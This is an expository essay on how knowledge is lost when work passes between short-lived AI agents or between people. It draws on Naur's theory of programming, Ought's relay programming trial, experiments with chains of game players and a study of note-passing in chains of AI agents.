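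Bodily skill is a separate case. In the 1930s, physicists at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a particle accelerator. Yet *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, an article on the CIA's website, reports that only people who had already built one managed to build another elsewhere. When Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist, wanted one in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. The graduates also brought facts that the papers may have left out, so this doesn't show how much of their contribution was manual skill. The $24 million for the Texas assembly plant also suggests that some skills fade without practice, even when nobody has left.

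Notes are a poor substitute for such skills, and shared weights add nothing if no copy has ever handled the equipment. This matters less for AI research, which happens mostly on computers. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues more broadly that models know much of the science in papers and textbooks but lack the craft that researchers pick up over years, such as how to make difficult cells grow or a simulation work properly. The article suggests that text files called "skills", which tell an agent how to do a task, can make some of this craft portable, and that laboratories can give agents their old notebooks. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist, has put parts of her own research process into such files. Google DeepMind is describing its own line of business, and it offers her experience rather than a measurement.

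Its two examples of craft are growing cells and running simulations, and the difference between them matters for AI research. Growing cells requires manual work and weeks of waiting. A simulation requires no manual work and often takes little time, so an agent without the craft can practice and write down what worked. The departing researcher's sense of which odd results are worth a second look is harder to classify. It involves no physical skill, but it may well be the kind of judgment that Naur thought nobody could write down.

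### Whether a model can rebuild a program's theory

Programmers have begun to apply Naur's argument to coding agents, and they draw opposite conclusions from it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) explains that if Naur was right, the model could not learn the theory of a program, and the human programmer would have to build and carry it alone. The paper contrasts this with the view that people can convey a theory in writing, and that well-composed prose is a very good way to do it. This view underlies literate programming, in which a programmer writes a program as an explanation for human readers.

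Monperrus accepts that agents keep nothing in mind between sessions and infers that the theory has to be kept outside them, mainly in code. Code has an advantage over prose because a machine can check it. In one simplified example, a program calculates radiation doses from a measurement of a treatment machine's output, and the programmer adds a test that repeats the measurement. If the output drifts, the test fails and somebody finds out, whereas a sentence in a note would become false without alerting anyone. In his sample of agents' work, about a quarter of the lines of code were written to find something out.

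This is a good way to preserve facts, but it doesn't address Naur's complaint, which was about changes that produce the right behavior and still damage the design. A test checks what a program does, so patches like group B's could pass every test.

A better reply is that today's models differ from the readers he had in mind. He argued that a theory can't consist of rules because it depends on recognizing similarities. But language models learn from examples instead of working from a list of rules, and other software trained this way now recognizes faces and tunes, two things he thought no rules could capture. If the general ability to see similarities is already in the weights, the documents only have to supply the particulars of one program.

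A model can also read far more of those particulars than group B could, including the program, the documentation and the history of past changes, and then check each proposed extension against all of them. This might have been enough in the compiler case, because the facilities that group B missed were in the documentation. The model can draft several versions of a change and compare how well each fits the existing structure. It doesn't need to recover exactly what the original programmers thought, because by Ryle's definition an instance has a theory of the program if it can explain the program, justify its parts and extend it well, however it gained that ability. If the old program proves too obscure, Naur's advice to start again takes much less work to follow when AI writes the code.

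This reply suggests that "strictly impossible" is too strong for software, but it does not show that reconstruction is reliable. A model can give a convincing but wrong explanation of why a piece of code was written, and once the original programmers have left, nobody can correct it. A program's history also records the changes they made more fully than the alternatives they rejected. In a relay, each new instance has to rebuild the theory for itself or trust a predecessor's version. If these versions differ slightly, rapid handoffs could cause as much decay in a few weeks as the compiler suffered in ten years.

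Starting over is also less attractive in research than in programming. A new team can rewrite a compiler from its specification, but a researcher who discards a predecessor's results has to repeat the experiments, and computing time may be the project's scarcest resource.

Group A's review of group B's plans suggests a test of whether a model has rebuilt a theory. Investigators could give an instance the documents and the history, ask it for changes that the documents don't mention, and have the original authors judge whether each change fits the design. Scoring only whether the program ran correctly could miss the kind of mistakes that group A caught.

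## People solving problems in short relays

Group B's programmers could go back to the compiler's documents day after day, but each successor in a relay of short-lived workers may have only minutes. Two experiments with people give mixed evidence on how much this matters. Programmers who took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles rarely finished them. But video game players who had two lives each learned about as fast as people who played alone for as long as they liked.

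### Ten minutes per programmer

In 2017 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed a game called relay programming. The first player receives a hard programming problem by email and has ten minutes to make some progress and write an email to the second player. New players continue in the same way until one of them has the answer. Shlegeris imagined that the first player might only pass on a list of small jobs, such as looking into one approach and reporting how promising it was. He guessed that building the visible part of an app would take less than twice as long this way, because the steps come in an obvious order. But he doubted that he could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French in ten-minute pieces, however many copies of himself took part.

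Ought, a research organization, tried the game from September to November 2018. Ought was studying factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can do complex thinking by dividing it into parts that each make sense without knowledge of the whole. Ben Goldhaber led the project and wrote it up with Owain Evans.

The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. A simple example is counting the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought's players would each have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone. In the relay, the first player started with only the problem, made notes in a shared document, and wrote code in a shared editor. After ten minutes, the next player took over the notes and code. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

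The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. That averages 72 minutes per problem, which is within the range one person would have needed. But a small group of regulars did much of the work and spread their time thinly across problems, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people. The other 15 got 50 minutes at most, so people abandoned some of the unsolved problems early.

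Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and their players were new to the game and might have learned to divide problems better with practice. So they concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient on Project Euler problems. Goldhaber later said he couldn't tell whether the choice of problems, the teams or the software was to blame.

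### The bug that 41 players missed

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent a combined total of almost seven hours on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers. The task is to count the numbers below 10<sup>40</sup> in which each digit differs from the next by exactly one, as in 45656, and all ten digits appear.

There are too many candidates to check individually, so the solution in *Problem 178* (Brumme, 2017) builds the numbers digit by digit. It tracks the latest digit, how many digits remain, and which of the ten digits have appeared so far. The digits that have appeared are recorded in a bitmask, a row of ten on-off switches. When a number is complete, the program counts it if all ten switches are on. The program is short and runs in less than a hundredth of a second.

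One line of the relay's code set the switch for a number's first digit to off. If the rest of the code worked like Brumme's, the program counted a number only when its first digit appeared again later in the number. It would have missed 9876543210, for example, because the 9 occurs only at the start. The program would have run without crashing and printed a large, plausible total, and the website's check would have shown only that the total was wrong.

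The mistake was still there when the last player finished. Goldhaber and Evans thought the program was too large and complex for anyone to find the faulty line in ten minutes. Each player had to understand the problem, then the chosen method, then the code earlier players had written, before they could spot a suspicious line. A programmer working alone would have done this reading once and had the rest of the seven hours to search. In the relay, the search started again every ten minutes unless somebody had noted which parts of the code were correct.

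The search was also hard to turn into a small job for the next player, because finding a bug usually requires knowing both what the program should do and how it does it. A test on a small case might have helped. Only one ten-digit number, 9876543210, meets both conditions, so for ten digits a correct program would count one and the faulty program would have counted zero. A player could have run that test in a minute or two, but somebody first had to understand the problem well enough to think of the test, and then leave it for the others.

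### What helped the relay players

One participant later described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes. He felt he made the most progress when a predecessor had left a specific task. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which he could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

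Players also found ways to shorten the reading. They labeled their notes in square brackets and struck out dead ends, so that later players could see what to skip. On another problem about primes, the document became so messy that some players used their turns to tidy it and write out the next steps. Tidying is worthwhile only if enough players follow. If a ten-minute cleanup saves each later player two minutes, it takes five of them to make up the time.

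Some chains went well. On a problem called Prize Strings, players built quickly on one another's work and got the right answer. On another, thirteen attempts produced an answer wrong by only a hundred-millionth, which still counted as a failure. Ought did not test any of these habits separately, so the evidence that they helped comes from reading the documents and what players remembered.

### Two lives and a message

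Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) report a relay that went much better in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. They arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten simple video games in which colored blocks moved around a screen. The instructions explained the controls but not the rules, so players had to discover which blocks were deadly and how to win. Each player had two lives per game and then wrote a message to the next person in the chain.

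The text box already contained the message the player had received, which they could edit, extend or delete. The received message also stayed on the screen during the game. Players earned a bonus that depended partly on how well the next person did, so they had a reason to write something useful.

The first players in the chains won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about 1.5 more than the one before. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with individuals from an earlier study who had learned alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average individual, after roughly the same number of lives. Games that individuals learned slowly were usually slow for the chains too, and the areas under the two sets of learning curves had a correlation of 0.87 across games. That correlation does not by itself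 show that chains learned as fast as individuals.

The chains managed this even though each new player started from the first level, while an individual who died continued from the last level reached. The chains' results also varied more. Sometimes a player failed on the first level of a game that the previous player had beaten completely. Players who did badly changed the message less, so it usually survived, and the next person could often master the game again.

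The comparison has weaknesses. The individuals came from a different study, which recruited people through another website, and unlimited lives may have made them more willing to experiment. Equal progress per life also doesn't mean equal progress per hour, since people in the chains spent extra time reading and writing messages.

Most of what a player needed to know was easy to put into words, such as "You die if you touch one of the moving squares." The most helpful messages gave concrete rules and instructions, and length made no difference once Tessler and colleagues controlled for content. A follow-up with similar games, *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025), found that written advice reduced the median number of attempts people needed from 4 to 2.25. Advice helped much less in games that depended on fast reactions, where players still had to practice. Bad advice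 could also do harm, as when one player was wrongly warned that the green blocks were dangerous and avoided them for the first three attempts. Colas and colleagues, among others, have also run chains of this kind with AI agents.

### How much of a turn goes to reading

Much of the contrast between the two relays comes from how much of their time people spent getting oriented. The median game message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth, which takes perhaps half a minute to read. Players in the last three generations spent a median of 57 minutes on the whole session, or less than six minutes per game, so they spent roughly a tenth of their time reading. Ought's programmers could spend most of a turn getting oriented, and sometimes all of it.

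If a turn lasts *T* minutes and the worker needs *R* minutes to find out where things stand, *T* − *R* minutes remain for the work. Suppose that *R* is eight minutes:

| Length of turn | Time left for work | Share of the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 20% |
| 20 minutes | 12 minutes | 60% |
| 1 hour | 52 minutes | 87% |
| 8 hours | 7 hours 52 minutes | 98% |

Doubling the turn from ten minutes to twenty gives each worker six times as much working time, while lengthening it from one hour to eight makes little difference to the share of each turn that is lost. A job that needs an hour of actual work would take one person 68 minutes, but a relay would need thirty ten-minute turns, or five hours, even if no information was lost between workers.

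The ten-minute players are worse off than this suggests, because they get their hour in two-minute pieces. Some steps, such as tracing an error through a long program, can't be done in two minutes. The notes and code also grow as a project continues, so *R* tends to rise. When it reaches *T*, the relay stops making progress, and adding more workers of the same kind doesn't help. Using more copies can therefore make up for what gets lost at each handoff only up to a point.

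The ratio explains only part of the contrast. A game player inherited a message but started a fresh game, while a programmer inherited code with other people's mistakes in it. Players also found out immediately when they had misunderstood a rule, but programmers working on the pandigital problem got no hint about where the error was.

### Where AI agents fall

Current AI agents resemble the game players on a small project, where they can read everything in minutes and then work for hours. On a large, unfamiliar project, they spend so much of their effort finding their way around that they are closer to Ought's programmers.

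*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 written proposals for new features in established software systems, which averaged 2.4 million lines of code. It tested 28 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it as an agent. Up to their first complete solution, the agents used 60.4 percent of their steps to find the relevant code. The average time per task ranged from 18 minutes to about three hours, depending on the combination. Some of that searching is not orientation as the table uses the term, since a programmer who knew the system well would also have to look some things up.

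Other measurements are similar. In *SWE-Pruner* (2026), reading files accounted for 76.1 percent of the tokens that coding agents used, and editing for 11.8 percent. The reading share is close to eight minutes in ten, but a share of tokens isn't a share of time, because a model reads a token much faster than it writes one. The company Cognition reports in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) that its agents often spent more than 60 percent of their first turn retrieving context.

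An AI instance's turn is often limited by the size of its context window rather than by time. The projects in LoLBench ranged from about 52,000 lines of code to 7.7 million. At roughly ten tokens per line, the smallest would fill about half of a million-token window, and the largest would need about 77 such windows. An instance can't read all of the largest project, so it has to search and know what to search for.

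Much of this reading is avoidable if somebody has recorded where to look. Sam-Bodden (2026), in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, told agents which code to edit and found that compressed versions of the files worked as well as whole ones, with a third of the tokens. But plain-language summaries were a poor substitute for the code being edited, since they were enough to answer only 4 of 45 questions about how it behaved. Notes for a successor should therefore give the location of the important code rather than replace it with a summary.

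The handoff itself also changes the ratio. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) report that successors that received notes or a full log needed 20 to 59 percent fewer steps than those that received only the files. But in a small simulated trial described in *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) found that a short note could replace an agent's history only when it listed the facts the agent needed.

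A research project like the six-month training effort has long waits while experiments run, so twenty minutes of reading would add little delay. The reading could still fill much of an instance's context window, forcing it to hand over sooner.

An instance can also lower the ratio by starting work before it has read enough. In the LoLBench trials, agents most often failed because they found only some of the code they had to change. Peng and colleagues then gave three agents a list of files and interfaces taken from the human programmers' solution. With the list, the strongest of the three solved 34 percent of the tasks, up from 14 percent, while its average time fell only from 58 minutes to 51. Part of that gain came from design decisions in the list, which even an experienced member of the project would have had to work out.

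## One AI agent with eight attempts against a chain of eight agents

An agent may struggle with inherited work because it had too much to read, or because its predecessors never passed on something it needed. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates these causes by giving agents very little to read. Each agent in a chain of eight makes one attempt and inherits a note of at most 300 characters, or about fifty words. The paper compares this chain with a single agent that makes eight attempts. For most of the models, the whole chain got about as far as the single agent had after four attempts.

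### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

Liu built 56 small interactive worlds around themes such as machines, crafts, trade and care. Nobody tells the agent the rules. In each life it plays one game and scores up to five marks, the fifth for reaching the goal. The next life in the same world has the same rules but a different situation, so an agent can't just pass on a list of moves that worked.

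In a made-up example of a hidden rule, a machine has four dials, each with a lamp above it, and one lamp is lit. The machine starts only if the player turns every dial once and turns the dial under the lit lamp last. An agent that works from left to right will succeed only if the lit lamp is on the far right. Many explanations fit what the agent sees in one game, but after several games with the lit lamp in different places, it can compare the games and find the explanation that fits them all.

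Once somebody has found the rule, it can be stated briefly, as in "Turn every dial once, and turn the one under the lit lamp last." Each of Liu's worlds comes with a similar statement, the designer's note, which covers all its rules in 300 characters. Every model could act on the rules when given this note. Models averaged at least 4.61 marks out of 5 with the note, and none averaged more than 2.21 without it.

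### What each agent received

Liu compared six conditions. The last four each consist of eight lives in a row.

| Condition | What an agent has at the start of a life |
|---|---|
| No information | Nothing |
| Designer's note | All the rules, in 300 characters |
| Relay (*R*) | A 300-character note from the previous agent, which wrote it from the note it had inherited and its own life |
| Compaction relay (*C*) | A 300-character note from the previous agent, which could also read the full record of every earlier life while writing |
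| Record relay (*F*) | The full record of every earlier life, and no note |
| Single agent (*M*) | Everything it saw and did in its own earlier lives |

The ordinary and compaction relays pass on the same kind of note and differ only in what the writer sees. In the ordinary relay, every note after the first summarizes the previous note and one agent's new work. In the compaction relay, every note summarizes the record itself, so an observation that the third agent left out of its note can still reach the eighth.

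All four eight-life conditions used the same games in the same order. The scores below are averages over lives five to eight, when the agents had had time to learn.

### What the chain lost

Liu tested six models from two providers. The strongest were OpenAI's gpt-6-astra and gpt-6.1-sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*, Sol nearly matches Astra on coding and professional work at a fifth of the price.

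| Model | No information | Relay | Single agent | Designer's note | Share of learning lost | Single-agent lives matched by eight relay lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 19% | 4.0 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 26% | 4.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 40% | 3.9 |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 48% | 2.5 |
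| gpt-6-luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 30% | 3.9 |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 39% | 3.0 |

The share lost is the relay's shortfall divided by the single agent's gain from experience. For example, gpt-6.1-sol gained 2.45 marks from its own experience (4.41 − 1.96) and its relay fell 0.64 marks short, so the share lost was 26 percent.

All six models did worse in the relay. The weaker ones rarely reached the goal in either condition, so counting completed games would have shown little of the drop in their performance. The human chains that Tessler and colleagues studied did about as well as people who played alone, but many of Liu's worlds take more than one life to work out, and nobody has yet tested people on them.

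Even so, fifty words per handoff preserved about three quarters of what gpt-6.1-sol learned as a single agent, and the relays' average scores were still rising at the eighth agent. Since copies are cheap, a laboratory might be willing to pay for eight attempts and get the value of four by a single agent. But it would have to run them one after another, so the relay would take about twice as long as a single agent to make the same progress, and in research each attempt may be an expensive training run.

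### Where the loss arose

A handoff in the ordinary relay replaces the agent, squeezes its knowledge into 300 characters, and does the squeezing again at every later handoff. The extra conditions let Liu measure the cost of each. If each letter stands for the average score in that condition, then

*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

This is always true because *F* and *C* cancel out. *M* − *F* is the loss from changing the agent, since the fresh agent has the whole record and lacks only the experience of having played. *F* − *C* is the loss from compressing the record once into a short note. *C* − *R* is the loss from writing each note from the previous note instead of from the record.

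On the ten worlds where gpt-6.1-sol lost most, the single agent averaged 4.24 marks, the record relay 4.29, the compaction relay 3.47 and the ordinary relay 1.65:

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82 = 2.59

The same calculation for all three models that played every condition, each on its own ten worst worlds, gives the following losses in marks.

| | gpt-6.1-sol | gpt-6-astra | gpt-5.6-terra |
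|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent | −0.05 | −0.49 | 0.30 |
| Compressing once | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Compressing repeatedly | 1.82 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Total | 2.59 | 1.31 | 2.03 |

Repeated compression caused most of the performance loss for the two strongest models, 70 percent for gpt-6.1-sol and 82 percent for gpt-6-astra. For gpt-5.6-terra, a single compression caused about as much loss as repeated compression, because the weaker model wrote poorer summaries even when it had the full record.

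These ten worlds were picked because they had the largest losses, so they include some where the relay did badly by chance, which makes repeated compression look more harmful than it is. On all 56 worlds, letting the writer see the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol had lost. On the 29 worlds where Liu ran the same test with gpt-6-astra, it recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost. These amounts are smaller than in the ten worlds, but repeated compression still accounts for most of the loss.

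Changing the agent did not detectably lower scores, although the measurement is imprecise. The 95 percent interval for gpt-6.1-sol runs from −0.57 to 0.53 marks, so a loss of half a mark could have gone unnoticed, and for gpt-5.6-terra the interval extends to 0.84. With gpt-6-astra, the fresh agents did somewhat better than the one that had played all the games. This may be because an agent that settled on a wrong theory in its second life keeps returning to it, while a fresh agent reads the same evidence without that history, but Liu did not test this.

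### Longer notes and different instructions

Liu tried two remedies on the same ten worlds, a longer note and a better request to the writer, and only the longer note helped much.

When notes could be 600 characters long instead of 300, the ordinary relay of gpt-6.1-sol scored 2.48 marks, up from 1.65. It scored 3.83 with 1,500 characters and 3.65 with 3,000, so the last increase in length didn't help. Liu suggests that a longer note partly substitutes for the record because it has room for observations as well as conclusions.

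Changing the instructions had much less effect. When Liu asked the writer to revise the inherited note, as Tessler's human players did, instead of composing a new one, the score was 1.98. A ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open scored 1.57 at 300 characters, and at 600 it did worse than a plain note. Liu also asked for 1,500-character notes that marked which rules the writer had verified and recorded what it could not explain. These scored 3.49, again below the plain request.

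Liu concludes that the length limit is not the main problem, since a writer with the full record did far better within the same 300 characters. However, the results for longer notes weaken the case against summarizing summaries. With 1,500-character notes, gpt-6.1-sol scored 3.47 in the compaction relay and 3.83 in an ordinary relay. The difference may be chance, but it gives no sign that repeated summarizing did harm at that length.

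Repetition may therefore do this much harm only when notes are very short. Real agents usually leave longer notes, but they also have far more to report than eight small games. The harm probably depends on how much of the material a note has to leave out, and the experiment can't show how much that would be in a six-month project.

### Rules that take several lives to see

Liu's explanation is that an agent can write down only what it has worked out. On the made-up machine, the first agent may turn the dials from left to right, succeed, and recommend doing so. The second tries this, fails, and reports that the advice is unreliable. Neither mentions which lamp was lit, because neither has any reason to think it matters. By the fourth life, the agents have together seen enough to identify the rule, but none of them has had two complete games to compare.

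A single agent can go back to the earlier games once it suspects that the lamps matter, and so can a newcomer with the full record. Even a conscientious writer could not have avoided this gap in the notes. The makers of Fogbank were in a similar position when they left the impurity out of their documents.

If this explanation is right, the loss should be small in worlds that an agent can understand in one life. Liu sorted the worlds by how soon a single gpt-6.1-sol agent first reached the goal. The relay lost 0.03 marks in the 13 worlds solved within two lives, 0.62 in the 20 solved in the third or fourth life, and 1.01 in the 23 solved later or never. For gpt-6-astra, the losses were 0.09, 0.65 and 0.56.

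The loss should also be small in worlds that a model can't learn at all, because a single agent there learns nothing that a handover could lose. Each model lost most in the worlds whose rules it could only just learn. The four weaker models made little progress in the machine worlds even as single agents, and their relays lost only 0.2 to 0.7 marks there. They lost more in worlds about tools, care and trade. The two strongest models lost little in care and trade but much more in the machine worlds, 2.23 marks for gpt-6.1-sol and 1.20 for gpt-6-astra.

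A better model can therefore reduce the loss on a given job without eliminating it from research in general, because laboratories will give better models harder problems, including some that one instance can't work out before it has to stop. The length of each turn also matters. An instance that works until it understands a result can write it down, while one whose session ends halfway leaves fragments that its successor may not be able to interpret.

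### Why the notes stopped improving

Liu also had a separate model grade the notes, fact by fact, against each world's rules. For gpt-6.1-sol, the note from the first life contained 30 percent of the facts on average. The share rose to 50 percent by the fifth life and stayed there. A fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89 percent of the time, and the next writer supplied a missing fact 14 percent of the time. Late notes got only 6 percent of the facts wrong, but writers repeated wrong statements more often than they corrected them.

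A rough calculation, which is not Liu's, shows that these rates are almost enough to produce the plateau. Let *p* be the share of facts that a note has right, and treat all the others as missing. The next note then has 0.89*p* + 0.14(1 − *p*) of them right. The share stops changing when each writer drops as many facts as it adds:

0.11*p* = 0.14(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.14 / (0.11 + 0.14) = 0.56

Starting from 30 percent, the formula gives 48 percent for the fifth note and 53 percent for the eighth, close to the observed 50 percent. The rates for gpt-6-astra, 87 and 15 percent, give a limit of 54 percent, and its notes also leveled off at 50 percent.

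Liu concludes that a chain is better at passing on a conclusion than at reaching one, which it does poorly. But the chain still loses 11 percent of the correct facts at every handoff. If the losses are independent, a fact in the first note has a 44 percent chance of staying in all seven that follow. Cutting the loss to 5 percent would raise the limit to 74 percent, a slightly larger gain than doubling the rate of new discoveries would bring. This assumes that all facts are alike. If some are obvious in every game and others almost never appear, more faithful copying would help less.

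Accuracy in chains of people levels off in much the same way. *Cultural Evolution with Sparse Testimony* (Whalen, Maurits and colleagues, 2014) arranged 927 people in 45 chains and asked each person to sort eight blocks into two groups. Each participant saw an unreliable detector test two, four or six of the blocks and received the previous person's complete sorting. When each person saw only two or four tests, accuracy generally improved over the early generations and then levelled off. People made more errors when the rule behind the groups was complicated.

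The mathematical model by Whalen and colleagues helps explain why. If an ideal reasoner passes on the probability of every possible answer, the next one receives the equivalent of all the evidence so far, and the chain eventually finds the truth. Passing on only the best guess leaves out how likely the alternatives were, so weak evidence can't build up across generations. *Iterated Learning and the Cultural Ratchet* (Beppu, 2009) likewise reports that knowledge can accumulate along a chain when learners tell one another how plausible different hypotheses are.

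Liu's ledger failed to help, even though it did roughly what this seems to recommend and listed rival explanations. The small space may be one reason. Another is that the ideal reasoner starts with a complete list of hypotheses, while an agent can list only those it has thought of. An agent that has never suspected the lamps can't tell its successor how plausible they are, but the record shows which lamp was lit whether or not anybody thought it mattered.

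Writers with access to the record found more of the facts. On the worlds that Liu has graded so far, which include those with the highest loss, gpt-6.1-sol's late notes contained 47 percent of the facts in the compaction relay and 24 percent in the ordinary relay. For gpt-6-astra, the shares were 54 and 40 percent. Even with the record, the notes lacked about half the facts.

### Summaries of summaries outside the games

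Other experiments have found heavy losses from repeated summarizing in tasks closer to office work, though none separates the causes as Liu does. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) placed 20 unusual project decisions in an 88-turn conversation. One was that the client had vetoed a popular database, and another was that a program should retry a failed request seven times instead of the usual three. The summaries retained 91 percent of the decisions after one round, 62 percent after two, and 46 percent after three.

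The three successive summaries were also 9, 17 and 31 times shorter than the original. Compressing the original once to the final length might have lost many of the same decisions, so we can't attribute all of the fall from 91 to 46 percent to repetition. Liu's compaction relay avoids this problem by keeping the length fixed.

Zahn and Chana also found that after losing a decision, the model kept working confidently and fell back on the usual default. Shared weights make this worse. A successor that doesn't know why the departing researcher wrote an ugly line of code will probably prefer a tidier version, and so will every other copy, because they all judge code the same way. Notes are therefore most useful where the project departs from what the model would do anyway.

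Rewriting can also erase most of a long note in a single step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which a model kept notes on how to complete tasks in simulated apps and rewrote all of them after each task. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the model's accuracy was 66.7 percent. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, below the 63.7 percent the model scored without notes.

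Zhang and colleagues avoid this by storing each lesson as a separate item. The model proposes additions and corrections, and ordinary software merges them into the list, so the model never has to reproduce the items that should stay. This should reduce the steady loss of correct facts that Liu observed, provided the list has room to grow, but it can't restore observations that were never recorded.

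### Fresh agents with the full record

The record relay results support using short-lived instances. In these worlds, an agent did not need to have played the earlier games itself, as long as it could read them. But the single agent was not a veteran in Patel's sense, because its weights stayed fixed and all its experience was text in its context window. A fresh copy had the same weights and nearly the same text, so it's not very surprising that it played as well. Liu's experiment can't show whether a person, or a model whose weights changed with practice, would have learned more than either. There was room to learn more, since the single agents still scored 0.42 to 2.67 marks below agents that had the designer's note.

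The worlds also leave out the tacit knowledge that worried Naur, because Liu designed them so that everything worth knowing fits into about fifty words. This lets researchers grade the notes, but it means the experiment doesn't test one of the main objections to relying on them. Liu claims only that researchers can measure the parts of the loss, not that the loss would be the same size in real work.

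Eight short games fit in a context window, but months of research may not. Zahn and Chana estimate that a window of a million tokens holds about 36,000 short facts and that a year of notes from an active research project can exceed this. Even if everything fits, the model may not be able to use it well. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an older model, could look up almost any single fact among 7,000, but it was right only 6 times out of 19 when a question required combining two facts out of 500. Finding a rule across several games is more like combining facts than looking one up.

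Agents can also do worse with a long record than with a short note drawn from it. *Beyond Retrieval* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a log of an earlier task that might help with a new one, across 2,391 tasks in websites, office software and simulated apps. Agents that received the log itself succeeded 51.6 percent of the time. When the model first used the log to write a short note for the new task, agents succeeded 62.3 percent of the time and used about half as many tokens, including those spent writing the note. The raw log was less useful when it was long, or when the names, files and dates in it no longer applied.

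The tasks that Li and colleagues used differed from the earlier ones in such details, whereas a successor on a research project continues the same work. Still, their method addresses a weakness of ordinary handoffs, in which a departing agent has to guess what its successor will need. Someone who writes the note later can see both the log and the new task. Each note also comes straight from the log rather than from an earlier summary.

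Whether notes or a full log works better depends on the task. On interrupted coding tasks, KC and Budathoki found that a full log saved successors more steps than notes did, though it made their opening prompt almost nine times as long. In the seven text games of *S3Gym* (2026), summaries helped when experience could be reduced to a few strategic rules, but the raw history was often better when success depended on exact details. Research needs both general lessons, such as one about unstable training, and exact details, such as the settings of the run that failed.

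Liu recommends keeping the raw record outside the context window and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. Engram, a system in which AI agents hand research on to one another, keeps such an archive. Storing the record is easy, but the writer still has to read it, and after six months may have to search it instead of reading it all. The writer will then look for what it already suspects is important. For example, an agent that searched the machine's archive for "dials" might never read the lines about the lamps.

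## Arriving cold at a codebase: newcomers and successor agents

Liu's agents had a few small games to hand over, but a large software project contains years of decisions, many of which its maintainers remember. Measuring what a newcomer loses by not knowing them requires giving the same job to a maintainer and a skilled outsider. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, did this on a very small scale. Other researchers have since measured how much work an AI agent saves when it takes over a coding job with its predecessor's notes as well as the files.

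### Maintainers and skilled outsiders

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR collected five issues (requests for a fix or a change) from its own code, recorded how long the maintainers took to resolve them, and had outside contractors try the same issues. Maintainers then graded the contractors' work as they would a colleague's, from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (acceptable as is).

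METR split one issue in two, which made six tasks, but it has times from both groups for only four.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that crashed | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Change a statistical calculation | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Half of the divided issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
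| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

METR puts the gap at 5 to 18 times. The true gap was larger on the statistical task, because after almost two hours the contractor still needed to make changes before a maintainer would accept the work.

The extra time newcomers take varies less than the ratio of their time to the maintainers'. It ranges from 64 to 93 minutes, as we would expect if a newcomer mainly needs a fixed amount of time to get oriented. A job that takes a maintainer eight hours might then take a newcomer nine or ten, but if newcomers take five times as long as maintainers, it would take a full working week. We can't tell from four short tasks which estimate is closer to the truth, and there is no contractor time for the one task that took a maintainer almost four hours.

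The contractors lacked some general technical knowledge as well as knowledge of the project. They asked questions such as "what is DVC?", about a tool the code relied on. The three models that METR tried on the same issues (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase. In about 30 attempts, none of them managed to add the comments, which took a maintainer five minutes. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do much better.

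The rest of the gap came from project context. The request for the statistical change was a single sentence about a calculation that did not reweight runs. A maintainer knew which weights were meant and where they belonged, but an outsider had to work this out. The contractor could have learned both from a good note, but METR was not testing notes, so its figures don't show how much of the gap one would close.

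### What time horizons leave out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. The human times come from skilled professionals who average about five years of relevant experience but are new to each task. METR also designs the tasks to be self-contained. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project. Results on METR's own issues support this reading, since the contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well and the maintainers' times did not.

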